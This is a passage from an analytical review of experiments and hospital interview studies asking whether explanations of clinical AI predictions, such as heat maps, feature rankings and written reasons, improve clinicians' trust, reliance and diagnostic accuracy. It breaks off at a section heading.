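In imaging, the counterpart of a ranking is a heat map of the regions that most influenced the model. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested one with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents. The neurosurgeons had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma (a brain tumour), from lower-grade gliomas on 25 MRI scans. Laboratory examination of the tumours had established the correct answers.

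The neurosurgeons judged each scan three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's prediction, and after also seeing the heat map. Their average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The AI was correct on about 88% of the same scans, so neurosurgeons who had seen its prediction did about as well as the AI, with or without the heat map.

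The heat maps changed few decisions. Among 759 decisions, the AI's prediction led to 44 changes, of which 36 were correct and eight were wrong. The heat maps then led to 13 more, nine correct and four wrong, for a net gain of five correct decisions. With so few changes, we cannot tell whether the maps helped the neurosurgeons separate good predictions from bad ones or the gain arose by chance.

Jin and colleagues had compared 16 methods and chosen the one whose maps best reflected what the model computed. That faithfulness was evidently not enough for the neurosurgeons, who found that the maps showed which regions the model had used, but not what it had detected there or why that mattered. One neurosurgeon could not understand why the map highlighted some dead tissue in a tumour but not other dead tissue nearby.

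The order of the three judgments may have reduced the heat maps' influence. Each neurosurgeon had already answered twice before seeing a map and may have been reluctant to change again. Jin and colleagues recognise this possible anchoring effect, the tendency to stay close to an earlier judgment. The maps might have had more influence if they had been shown together with the prediction, as explanations are in much clinical software.

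The researchers also recorded trust on a scale from 0 to 10. Among the 29 neurosurgeons who finished the survey, average trust rose from 5.3 before they knew anything about the AI to 6.7 after they saw its accuracy figures. It was 6.6 after they had used the predictions and heat maps on the 25 scans. The maps could still have increased trust, because the final rating covers predictions and maps together, and predictions that the neurosurgeons thought were wrong could have offset the gain.

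*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports an experiment in which more detailed AI output seemed to make diagnosis worse. Twenty-eight clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with the AI's classification. The next three versions successively added the probability of each diagnosis, the estimated location of the tumour, and separate high- and low-confidence estimates of that location. None of these is a feature ranking, but the experiment tests the same idea, that showing more of a model's output will build trust and improve decisions.

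The clinicians were more accurate with AI than without it. Their accuracy was about 74% with the classification alone or with probabilities added, but only 66% to 67% with the two versions that showed the tumour's location. Trust did not differ significantly between any of the versions, although it was higher with all of them than before the experiment. The most detailed version also took longer to use, and clinicians found it less understandable than the classification alone.

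A drop of seven percentage points is less than one image in a set of ten. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, with the most detailed last, so fatigue may have contributed to the errors and the poorer ratings. The paper calls the images tissue scans in some places, ultrasound in another and mammograms elsewhere, so it is hard to judge how difficult the task was. The experiment gives reason to doubt that more detail always helps, but it does not show that explanations harm diagnosis.

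The five experiments measured trust and reliance in different ways, so the figures below are comparable within each row but not between rows.

| Experiment | Task | Explanation | Stated trust or related rating | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | Choosing drug and fluid doses for sepsis | List of five features | Usefulness about 2 out of 5; unrelated to adherence | Fluid dose shift of 90 ml/h with advice alone, 85 ml/h with the list added | No known correct answer |
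| Sivaraman and colleagues | Choosing treatment for sepsis | SHAP chart of five features | Usefulness up 0.83 and effect on confidence up 1.08 on seven-point scales | Full agreement about 42% with or without the chart | No known correct answer |
| Laxar and colleagues | Estimating survival | Ranking with random values | Recalled trust 4 out of 10 without it, 7 with it | Weight of advice 0.35 without it, 0.31 with it | Not reported |
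| Jin and colleagues | Grading brain tumours | Heat map | 6.7 out of 10 after accuracy figures, 6.6 after use of predictions and maps | 13 of 759 decisions changed after the map | 87.7% with advice alone, 88.5% with the map added |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Classifying breast images | Probabilities and tumour location | No significant change between versions | Agreement slightly lower with the most detailed version | About 74% with advice alone, 66% to 67% with location added |

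### Why trust can rise while decisions stay the same

Only two of these experiments, by Sivaraman and colleagues and by Laxar and colleagues, found that a ranking improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, and decisions did not move closer to the AI's advice in either one. One reason may be that clinicians rate the system as a whole but make decisions about a particular patient. A doctor can approve of software that shows the reasons for its advice and still find that those reasons do not justify a different dose.

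Physicians in Vienna who said they trusted the software more did tend to give its advice more weight, with a correlation of 0.56. But the comparison between the two displays does not support the idea that anything that raises trust will also raise reliance. Some physicians may be more willing than others to accept a computer's advice, which could affect both their trust scores and their estimates. Adding a chart would not necessarily change that willingness.

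Nagendran and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect. The recommended dose alone may have moved most doctors as close to the AI's recommendation as they were willing to go, so the ranking could not move them further. The brain tumour experiment fits this idea well. After seeing the prediction, the neurosurgeons agreed with the AI in 87% of their decisions, so the heat map could increase agreement only in the remaining 13%.

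A simple ceiling effect is harder to defend for the other experiments, because the explanations had plenty of room to increase reliance. In Vienna, physicians typically moved only a third of the way toward the AI's estimate, and the clinicians studied by Sivaraman and colleagues fully agreed with it less than half the time. Any ceiling would have to be a limit on how much these clinicians were willing to defer to a machine, which the experiments did not measure separately.

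Weak explanations are a more convincing reason in several cases. A ranking usually lists information the doctor already has. If it shows that high lactate and low blood pressure raised the predicted risk, a competent doctor has probably already considered both and has no new reason to revise the initial estimate. If it shows an unfamiliar feature, the doctor may suspect a fault. Nagendran and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because finding patterns that clinicians miss is supposed to be one of AI's strengths, yet explanations based on those patterns are unlikely to persuade clinicians.

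The effect of an explanation may also depend on the reader's expertise. In a chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Nagendran and colleagues cite, explanations improved the accuracy of non-specialist physicians but not of specialists. All the experiments in the table used clinicians who worked in the relevant field, so they may have had less to gain from an explanation than an emergency doctor reading an X-ray without a radiologist available.

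Clinicians might not consult the explanation in most cases. Jin and colleagues asked the 35 neurosurgeons before each heat map whether they wanted to see it. Twenty-three said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, and five never did. They were more likely to want the map when they disagreed with the AI. An average over all cases therefore mixes a few where the explanation might matter with many where the doctor does not want it. Analysing the disagreements separately could give a better estimate of the explanation's effect, but it would require many more cases.

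A ranking could help doctors without changing the average if they accepted more good advice and rejected more bad advice. But that should raise accuracy, and the brain tumour experiment found no clear increase. The sepsis experiments could not test this because they had no correct answers to compare decisions against.

People can also change their behaviour without reporting a change in trust. Rezaeian and colleagues cite a sales-prediction experiment by Wang and colleagues in which SHAP explanations improved people's decisions and increased their reliance on the AI but did not significantly affect their reported trust. That task was not medical, however, and its explanations may have been more likely to provide new information.

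Evidence of performance, which a feature ranking does not provide, seems to increase trust more dependably. One example is the neurosurgeons' response to the accuracy figures. Rezaeian and colleagues also cite work by Ahn and colleagues in which feedback on outcomes affected both trust and task performance more than explanations did. Some of the clinicians Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed said their trust would depend on published evidence that the system improved patients' outcomes.

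### What a systematic review counts

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models, and its totals look much more favourable. A positive effect was reported by 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence, and by 23 of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions or diagnostic accuracy.

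The second total does not mean that explanations improved decisions in 23 studies, because Ud Din and colleagues allowed comparisons with either unexplained AI or no AI. They count the brain tumour experiment as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, although almost all of that increase came from the prediction. Elsewhere in the review, they state that the heat map added no significant benefit. If they counted only what explanations add to the same advice, this study, and perhaps others, would no longer be positive.

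Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. The reviewers judged only eight to be at low risk of bias, including the experiments on brain tumours and breast images. (Their three risk categories add up to 52, one more than the number of studies.) A simple count gives a study with four clinicians as much weight as one with 45, and small studies are more likely to produce a large effect by chance. If researchers publish positive results more readily than null ones, that will also make the count too favourable.

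Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heat maps and similar methods often improve clinicians' perceptions but rarely produce measurable gains in diagnosis in the better-controlled studies. They are more optimistic about explanations that use similar cases, counterfactuals or medical concepts. The strongest study they cite for counterfactuals had 118 participants, who were not experts. It compared counterfactuals with two kinds of heat map but not with the prediction alone, so it can show which explanation worked better but not whether any of them helped.

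The review covers only imaging, but lists of laboratory values and vital signs are most common with models built on health records. The experiments on sepsis treatment and survival estimates are more direct evidence about those lists, although none of them concerned diagnosis.

In the breast image experiment, clinicians agreed with the AI slightly less when they saw the most detailed explanations. It is therefore doubtful that their lower accuracy is a sign that detailed explanations encourage overreliance, as Ud Din and colleagues suggest in their review. The clinicians may instead have rejected correct advice, become confused or grown tired.

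## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

An explanation that makes people more willing to follow all of an AI's advice can raise their average accuracy and still make them worse at catching its errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured this effect in 623 members of the public, who tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also read a paragraph by a large language model explaining the prediction.

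When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 13.4 points with the paragraph. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 points with the paragraph. The paragraph therefore added 4.8 points when the advice was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the advice is right, then

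$$\text{net effect of the paragraph}=4.8\,p-6.5\,(1-p)$$

With the AI right in ten of 12 cases, the explanatory paragraph raised average accuracy by 2.9 points. That gain was not statistically significant, but the extra harm from wrong advice was. On these figures, the paragraph would lower average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time. The average can therefore hide the harm the explanation does when the AI is wrong, which is when a human check matters most.

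Experiments that use only correct advice cannot detect this harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in its experiment was correct. The researchers did this to keep the study to a reasonable length, and they acknowledge that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

### A biased model for respiratory failure

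In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave biased advice to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

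The nine vignettes included two without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with explanations. The explanations were image-based, like the heat maps in the brain tumour experiment, not ranked lists of features.

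A systematically biased model repeats the same kind of mistake, for instance whenever a patient has a certain characteristic. Explanations should help clinicians notice these mistakes, because they might show the shared cause. The table gives the change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
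| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased model, or about a fifth. The confidence interval for that recovery runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Even with explanations, clinicians did clearly worse with the biased model than with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that recent regulatory guidance called for explanations to mitigate models' errors. Their result gives regulators little reason to rely on explanations for this, though a modest benefit remains possible.

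There is no sign that these explanations made wrong advice more persuasive, unlike the paragraphs in the melanoma experiment. Clinicians were slightly more accurate with them whether the model was sound or biased, as they would be if the explanations helped, but the experiment was too small to show whether the pattern is real.

We can also use the table to estimate how much bias would cancel the benefit of the AI. The estimate assumes that the model is biased for some patients and sound for the rest, and that the effects in the table hold for each group. Clinicians shown only predictions would do worse with the AI than without it once the biased group exceeded about 20% of patients. With explanations, the threshold would be about 33%. The gap between these thresholds depends on two small differences that may not be real, but either way a fairly common bias could cancel the gain from an otherwise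 helpful model.

Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to recognise a pattern. Developers can check hundreds of explanations for the same odd feature, which may partly explain why they have had some success at finding planted faults.

Wrong advice also had a large effect in a randomised chest X-ray experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. A fictional AI gave each physician six correct suggestions and two wrong ones. For some physicians, boxes on the X-ray marked the regions the AI's diagnosis was based on. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the boxes and 85.3% with the comparison image. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with the boxes and 26.1% with the comparison image, a difference that was not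 statistically significant.

Physicians who saw the boxes also moved towards the AI's diagnosis faster, whether or not it was right. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification, which is a reasonable concern, although a box may also take less time to check than a second X-ray. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either format was better or worse than advice alone. Radiologists made the explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how physicians respond to realistic explanations, not whether a real model's explanations reveal its mistakes.

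### Feature rankings beside unsafe doses

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes how an explanation is supposed to protect a patient. A doctor who receives an unsafe recommendation reads the explanation, notices a flaw or finds nothing that would justify such an unusual recommendation, and rejects the advice. This protection fails if the doctor does not look at the explanation, if the explanation has no visible flaw, or if the doctor sees the flaw and follows the advice anyway.

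The team put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite and tracked where they looked with eye-tracking glasses. The suite had a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by an experimenter. The physicians examined six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for each. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the physicians could confirm or change their own. The recommendations were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for two.

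Four explanations appeared on the screen with each recommendation: a ranking of the five most important features, the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, the margin by which the AI rated its recommended doses above the alternatives, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per patient when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the additional looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to confirm that difference.

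The physicians' final vasopressor doses differed from the AI's by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when its advice was unsafe, compared with 0.04 when it was safe. Some of that gap would exist regardless of how physicians responded, because an extreme recommendation is further from any sensible dose. For fluid, the differences were similar, at 155 ml/h for unsafe advice and 171 ml/h for safe advice. Still, Nagendran and colleagues found that physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, and that attention to the explanations did not clearly account for this. An experienced doctor can recognise a wildly wrong dose without reading an explanation. The team deliberately used extreme errors, so the results are weaker evidence about mistakes that are harder to spot.

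Relative to its size, the feature ranking attracted the least attention of the four explanations. Physicians looked at it about 3.3 times as much as they would have by chance, compared with 4.2 to 6.1 times for the others. This may only be because a bar chart is quicker to read than a block of text. Physicians rated the explanations as fairly useful overall, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. The same team had found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour in an earlier prescribing experiment.

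A more serious limitation is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so nothing in the ranking could have shown a physician that the dose was wrong. The experiment can therefore show whether doctors turn to explanations when advice alarms them, but not whether the ranking from a faulty model would help them notice the fault.

Nagendran and colleagues cite two other experiments in which people did not use explanations to reject bad advice. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) studied a tool that helps clinicians choose antidepressants and found that explanations did not stop them from following intentionally poor recommendations. This may be a more realistic test than one that recommends a dangerous vasopressor dose, because several antidepressants can be reasonable for the same patient and a poor choice is less likely to look obviously wrong.

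The other experiment, by Shafti and colleagues, did not involve clinicians. Advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but a good explanation had no more effect than a poor one. People may have taken any explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. The physicians in Vienna may have made a similar inference from their partly invented ranking.

### Sound insulin doses with scrambled explanations

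He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, kept the advice the same but made the explanation worse. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten items that most influenced each recommendation. Each item is either a single feature, such as a glucose reading, or a combination of two features.

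Eight clinicians prescribed insulin for 40 past cases. Four had one to three years of experience, and four had more. They judged every case three times, at least a week apart, first on their own, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses. The clinicians' average error fell from 1.14 units on their own to 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the explanation added. Their confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

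The explanation alone did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Only the fall from 1.14 to 0.89 was significant, and it combines the effects of the dose and the explanation. Everyone also completed the three rounds in the same order, so practice with the cases could explain some of the improvement. He and colleagues nevertheless suggest that explanations may sometimes be necessary for a model to work. Their data support only the weaker claim that the full system helped junior clinicians prescribe more accurately and made both groups more confident.

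For ten cases, the researchers made the explanation faulty by shuffling the contributions among the features, so the effect of a high glucose reading might appear beside the patient's age. Experts checked that none of the resulting items described a rare but plausible situation. The clinicians did not know that these explanations were faulty, and the AI's recommended dose stayed the same.

The faulty explanations weakened the system's benefit and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior clinicians. This finding rests on about 40 decisions, from four junior clinicians who each saw ten cases. It also depends on a score that combines dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. Doctors who read a nonsensical explanation have good reason to become less confident, because they cannot know that the dose is sound, so part of the apparent harm may be a reasonable drop in confidence.

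The result suggests that these clinicians paid attention to what the explanation contained, unlike the participants in Shafti's experiment. If so, a poor explanation can lead an inexperienced doctor away from good advice. But the experiment did not tamper with the AI's doses, so it could not show whether doctors would use a strange explanation to catch a bad dose. Nagendran and colleagues describe a design that could test this, in which safe or unsafe advice comes with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

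### Explanations adjusted to fit medical knowledge

The unspoiled explanations in the insulin study were themselves the product of deliberate changes. Doctors reviewed early versions and objected to items that conflicted with medical knowledge. He and colleagues turned the objections into constraints on the software that calculates the explanation. In simplified form, the software looks for the set of contributions $\alpha$ that minimises

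$$\text{misfit}(\alpha)+\sum_k \lambda_k\,\text{Constraint}_k(\alpha)$$

The misfit measures how badly the contributions reproduce the dosing model's output when the software replaces some of the patient's data. Each constraint adds a penalty if the explanation breaks a medical rule, and $\lambda_k$ sets the size of that penalty. The calculation doesn't change the dosing model, so the recommended dose stays the same.

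The constraints brought the explanations closer to expert judgment. For each prediction, three endocrinologists named the three features they considered most influential. The share of those features that appeared among the explanation's top ten items rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. The share of items that experts judged correct in feature, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. We should expect better agreement, because the developers wrote medical rules into the explanations and doctors then judged them against medical knowledge.

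These figures measure plausibility, which may have improved while faithfulness declined. If the explanation that best fits the model breaks a rule, adding the rule cannot improve the fit and will usually worsen it. The loss could be small, though, because the software estimates the contributions from a sample of altered records, and several quite different explanations may fit that sample almost equally well. Using a medical rule to choose among them could then be sensible. Agreement with experts doesn't measure faithfulness, so the researchers would have to compare the misfit before and after adding the rules to find out whether it declined, and by how much.

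In one of the researchers' examples, a patient's insulin dose before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and the glucose reading after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would treat this as a reason to give more insulin, but the original explanation showed the combination lowering the recommended dose. After the researchers added a constraint, the explanation showed it raising the dose.

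The constraint fixed a mistake if the original explanation misdescribed the model, but it hid a dangerous fault if the model had learned to give less insulin in this situation. The researchers could tell which was true by changing the insulin and glucose records, rerunning the dosing model and seeing which way its recommendation moved.

The model may really depend heavily on what doctors prescribed before. SHAP and another standard method, integrated gradients, both gave great weight to past insulin injections, including some that did not match the type of insulin the model was recommending. He and colleagues treated this as a shortcoming of the two methods. But past insulin doses were also influential when they measured permutation importance, which tests the model directly. Relying on past prescriptions could work well on an ordinary day but badly when a patient's condition suddenly changes.

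Another constraint stops the explanation from overemphasising missing records. But if a missing record changed the recommendation, the doctor needs to know, because the advice then depends partly on what the staff failed to write down, and the doctor might want to take a new reading before following it. The motive for the constraint is understandable, since a line about a glucose reading missed two days ago seems to offer little help with today's dose. Yet the model still depends on the missing record after the line is removed, and the doctor, who is best able to fill the gap, can no longer see this. Developers could instead show missing data as a separate warning and keep the unconstrained explanation for whoever audits the model.

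If developers force a model's explanations to obey medical rules, doctors cannot use those explanations to notice when the model breaks those rules.

### Primary care doctors and skin disease

A counterpart to the melanoma experiment with members of the public tested 153 primary care physicians, and both experiments were published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction and were not misled by incorrect AI assistance, but both findings are less certain than they sound.

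Xu and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see an AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images, or reasons written by a language model. Each physician examined 12 photographs of skin conditions, most of them drawn from four diseases, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the prediction alone raised that by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with written reasons raised it by 17.7. The confidence interval for the 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the written reasons. Physicians who saw the prediction alone did best on average, but the experiment did not establish that adding explanations reduced accuracy.

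When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, which allows a physician to check an explanation against medical knowledge. But accuracy may also have held steady because it started at only 11.5%, which left little room for it to fall. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis scores the same as before. In the respiratory failure experiment, where clinicians started at 73.0%, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, which is nearly the entire starting accuracy of the physicians in the skin study. A better measure of resistance would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

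To test the effect of expertise more directly, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and found a higher proportion of "deferential" participants among them than among the physicians. They counted people as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. But a weak diagnostician who ignored the AI could easily meet that definition by misdiagnosing every case the AI got wrong. The definition therefore makes less skilled people look more deferential whether or not they follow the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had performed worse before they saw any advice.

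Written reasons did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons, and the advantage over the other explanations persisted when the AI was wrong. A primary care doctor who knows when a diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Explanations might therefore make care safer without improving the doctor's own diagnoses, but the experiment did not measure referrals.

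### Better formats, training and a first judgement

One reasonable objection is that many of these experiments used poor explanations. *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* supports this objection by showing that format can matter. Explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with the same kind of AI without explanations. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless lesions, so a doctor can't score well just by always choosing the more common answer.) However, this overall gain could come from following more good advice, rejecting more bad advice, or both.

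In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students (about 15% were students) to assess eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. Each kind came with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Participants gave their highest ratings to a box around the suspicious region combined with a written report. But across all the formats, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Even with the highest-rated format, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

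The study is a poor guide to which format works best because it used only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per format, so an unusually hard X-ray could make a good format look bad. It does show that clinicians can find an explanation clear and complete and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, the doctors in Pavia agreed with most of the predictions counted as incorrect.

Those doctors had watched a training video, which suggests that learning to read an explanation is not enough. Clinicians in the Sepsis ImmunoScore study read SHAP charts of familiar measurements almost perfectly. They need to learn when a model is likely to be wrong, and a lesson on what the bars mean will not teach them that. Training on cases where the model fails, with the correct answers revealed afterwards, would come closer to teaching that skill. It would also teach them about the model's performance,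 which they could learn without any feature ranking.

Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is the easiest of the three proposals to test, and Xu and colleagues tested it. They randomly assigned physicians either to diagnose first and then see the AI's output, or to see the output first and then reconsider with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But when the AI came first and gave written reasons, the proportion of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher. They also report that when the AI was wrong, outcomes were worse if physicians saw its output first.

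They call this clear evidence for letting the human decide first, but that is too strong, because final accuracy was equal and their measure of deference was flawed. Judging first did not reduce overall accuracy, and it gives the doctor an answer to compare with the AI's. But it does not prevent every error. The neurosurgeons in the brain tumour experiment also answered first, and the AI still led them to make some wrong changes to their answers. Any protection comes from the order of the decisions, so a hospital could have doctors answer first with or without a feature ranking.

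## What has been seen in hospitals that use these systems

Hospital staff can work with one system for months and see what happens to the patients it flags, whereas clinicians in most experiments spend a few hours at most with an unfamiliar system and seldom learn whether its advice was right. In interviews, hospital staff with this longer experience mostly said they trusted the system because of that experience, their training or colleagues' recommendations, and less because of its lists of contributing factors.

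### Trust in a system that gave no reasons

Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, estimated every emergency patient's chance of developing sepsis within four hours. Its screen showed a coloured card for each patient. Black meant the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange and yellow meant high, medium and low risk. The screen did not show which features had produced the colour. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the cards remotely, reviewed the charts of patients with black or red cards, and phoned the emergency physician.

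Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months after the launch. The nurses said their trust had grown as they watched the system correctly identify patients with sepsis. The project team had also given them figures on its success. The physicians trusted it less, because they had seen it miss patients and raise false alarms. Several wanted to hear about cases of sepsis that they had missed and the system had caught.

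The lack of reasons did cause trouble when physicians asked why a patient who did not look septic was at high risk, as they sometimes did, and the nurse on the phone could not tell them. One physician suspected that the model gave too much weight to blood cultures, because a call from Sepsis Watch seemed to come an hour after every order for one. But doctors order blood cultures when they suspect an infection, so a worsening patient could have prompted both the order and the call, and the physician had only the timing as evidence. A faithful feature ranking would have helped to settle the question.

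If the physician was right, some alerts only reflected a doctor's existing suspicion, which is a known danger in sepsis models that use treatment orders. A nurse watching the cards would still have counted those alerts as correct, so the nurses' good experience and the physician's complaint may involve some of the same patients.

Physicians who did not trust an alert still reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner, so Sepsis Watch could influence care without their trust. These accounts may be somewhat biased in its favor, because four of the 15 participants had helped to develop the system and five of the model's inventors co-wrote the paper.

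### Lists that clinicians seldom consulted

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, studied a sepsis system that did offer reasons. They interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital, all of whom had used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) for at least six months. The TREWS screen listed the measurements in the model with the patient's values and starred the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaced each value with the population average, recalculated the risk, and selected the features that changed the risk most. Clinicians saw no numerical ranking and could not tell from a star alone whether a value had raised or lowered the risk.

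Other demands on the clinicians' time limited how much they explored these stars. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked each measurement against a fixed threshold. But they did not think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients, reading about its validation, and hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it. They also valued training sessions where they could question the design, and the chance to adjust the alerts' sensitivity.

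Physicians could also check an alert by examining the patient. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so that physicians had something to verify at the bedside. A list of factors might matter more when an alert comes before any visible sign. But when interviewers asked what would persuade clinicians to act on such an early alert, the answers included evidence from clinical trials and seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed an alert.

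Clinicians may also not read a list because they don't know it exists. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and one nurse who had used the sepsis module in Epic, a widely used electronic record system. The module calculates what percentage of the risk score each factor contributed, but these percentages were so deep in the interface that only one of the six, a physician, knew about them. That physician and three others found the score hard to interpret, and all six ended up ignoring the module.

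Clinicians may not look at the score either. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact perceived usefulness* (2024), 12 clinicians worked through cases in a simulated patient record that displayed a warning score. They discussed the score only after interviewers asked about it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a survey of 180 nurses and 107 providers about 362 sepsis alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers said an alert had changed how they managed the patient. Where few alerts change care, an explanation can influence few decisions unless it makes the alerts more convincing.

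### Checking a score against one's own impression

The system with the most detailed explanation was CONCERN, which predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. It relies on nurses documenting differently when they are worried about a patient. A green, yellow or red circle shows the risk, and clicking it opens a dashboard that shows how much each of five categories of feature counted for that patient, along with the records behind it. The categories are the content of nursing notes, their frequency, the frequency of vital-sign checks, the frequency of comments on vital signs, and medication administration.

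For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems for In-Hospital Deterioration* (2022), Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had used CONCERN for one to six months at two Massachusetts hospitals. Some wanted to see what had gone into a score before deciding whether to trust it, so understanding mattered more to them than to the TREWS users. Others did not know how the system arrived at its colours, although the dashboard was one click away. The pandemic had limited in-person training.

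The TREWS users' longer experience may explain part of this contrast, since explanations may matter less once clinicians have formed an initial opinion of a tool. The interviewers also asked different questions. Schwartz and colleagues based theirs on a theory that understanding and perceived accuracy are sources of trust, which made clinicians more likely to talk about both.

Knowing the categories helped some clinicians judge the model. One nurse, who had always written one note at the end of a shift whether or not anything had happened, doubted that the frequency of notes could predict deterioration. A physician thought a misleading yellow circle had appeared because the patient needed frequent documentation for other reasons. People hope feature rankings will prompt checks like these, but the checks depended on knowing how hospital staff keep records, which a developer might not know.

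The same knowledge could also make the model less accurate. Some nurses said they had changed their documentation, or would change it, to make the score match their own view of the patient. The model learned from records that nurses wrote without a score in mind, so it may not predict as well from records written to influence the score.

Clinicians mainly judged CONCERN's accuracy by whether it matched their own impression of the patient. They also gave weight to published studies and to colleagues' stories of patients whose decline the system had caught early. A match is poor evidence of accuracy here, because some of it is built into the system. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and writes more, which turns the circle yellow or red, and the nurse sees a color that matches the worry. A warning is also most valuable when nobody is worried yet, which is when a clinician who expects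 a match is most likely to dismiss it. Some clinicians avoided this problem by treating the score as one piece of information among many, and a mismatch did not discourage them from using it.

### What clinicians wanted instead

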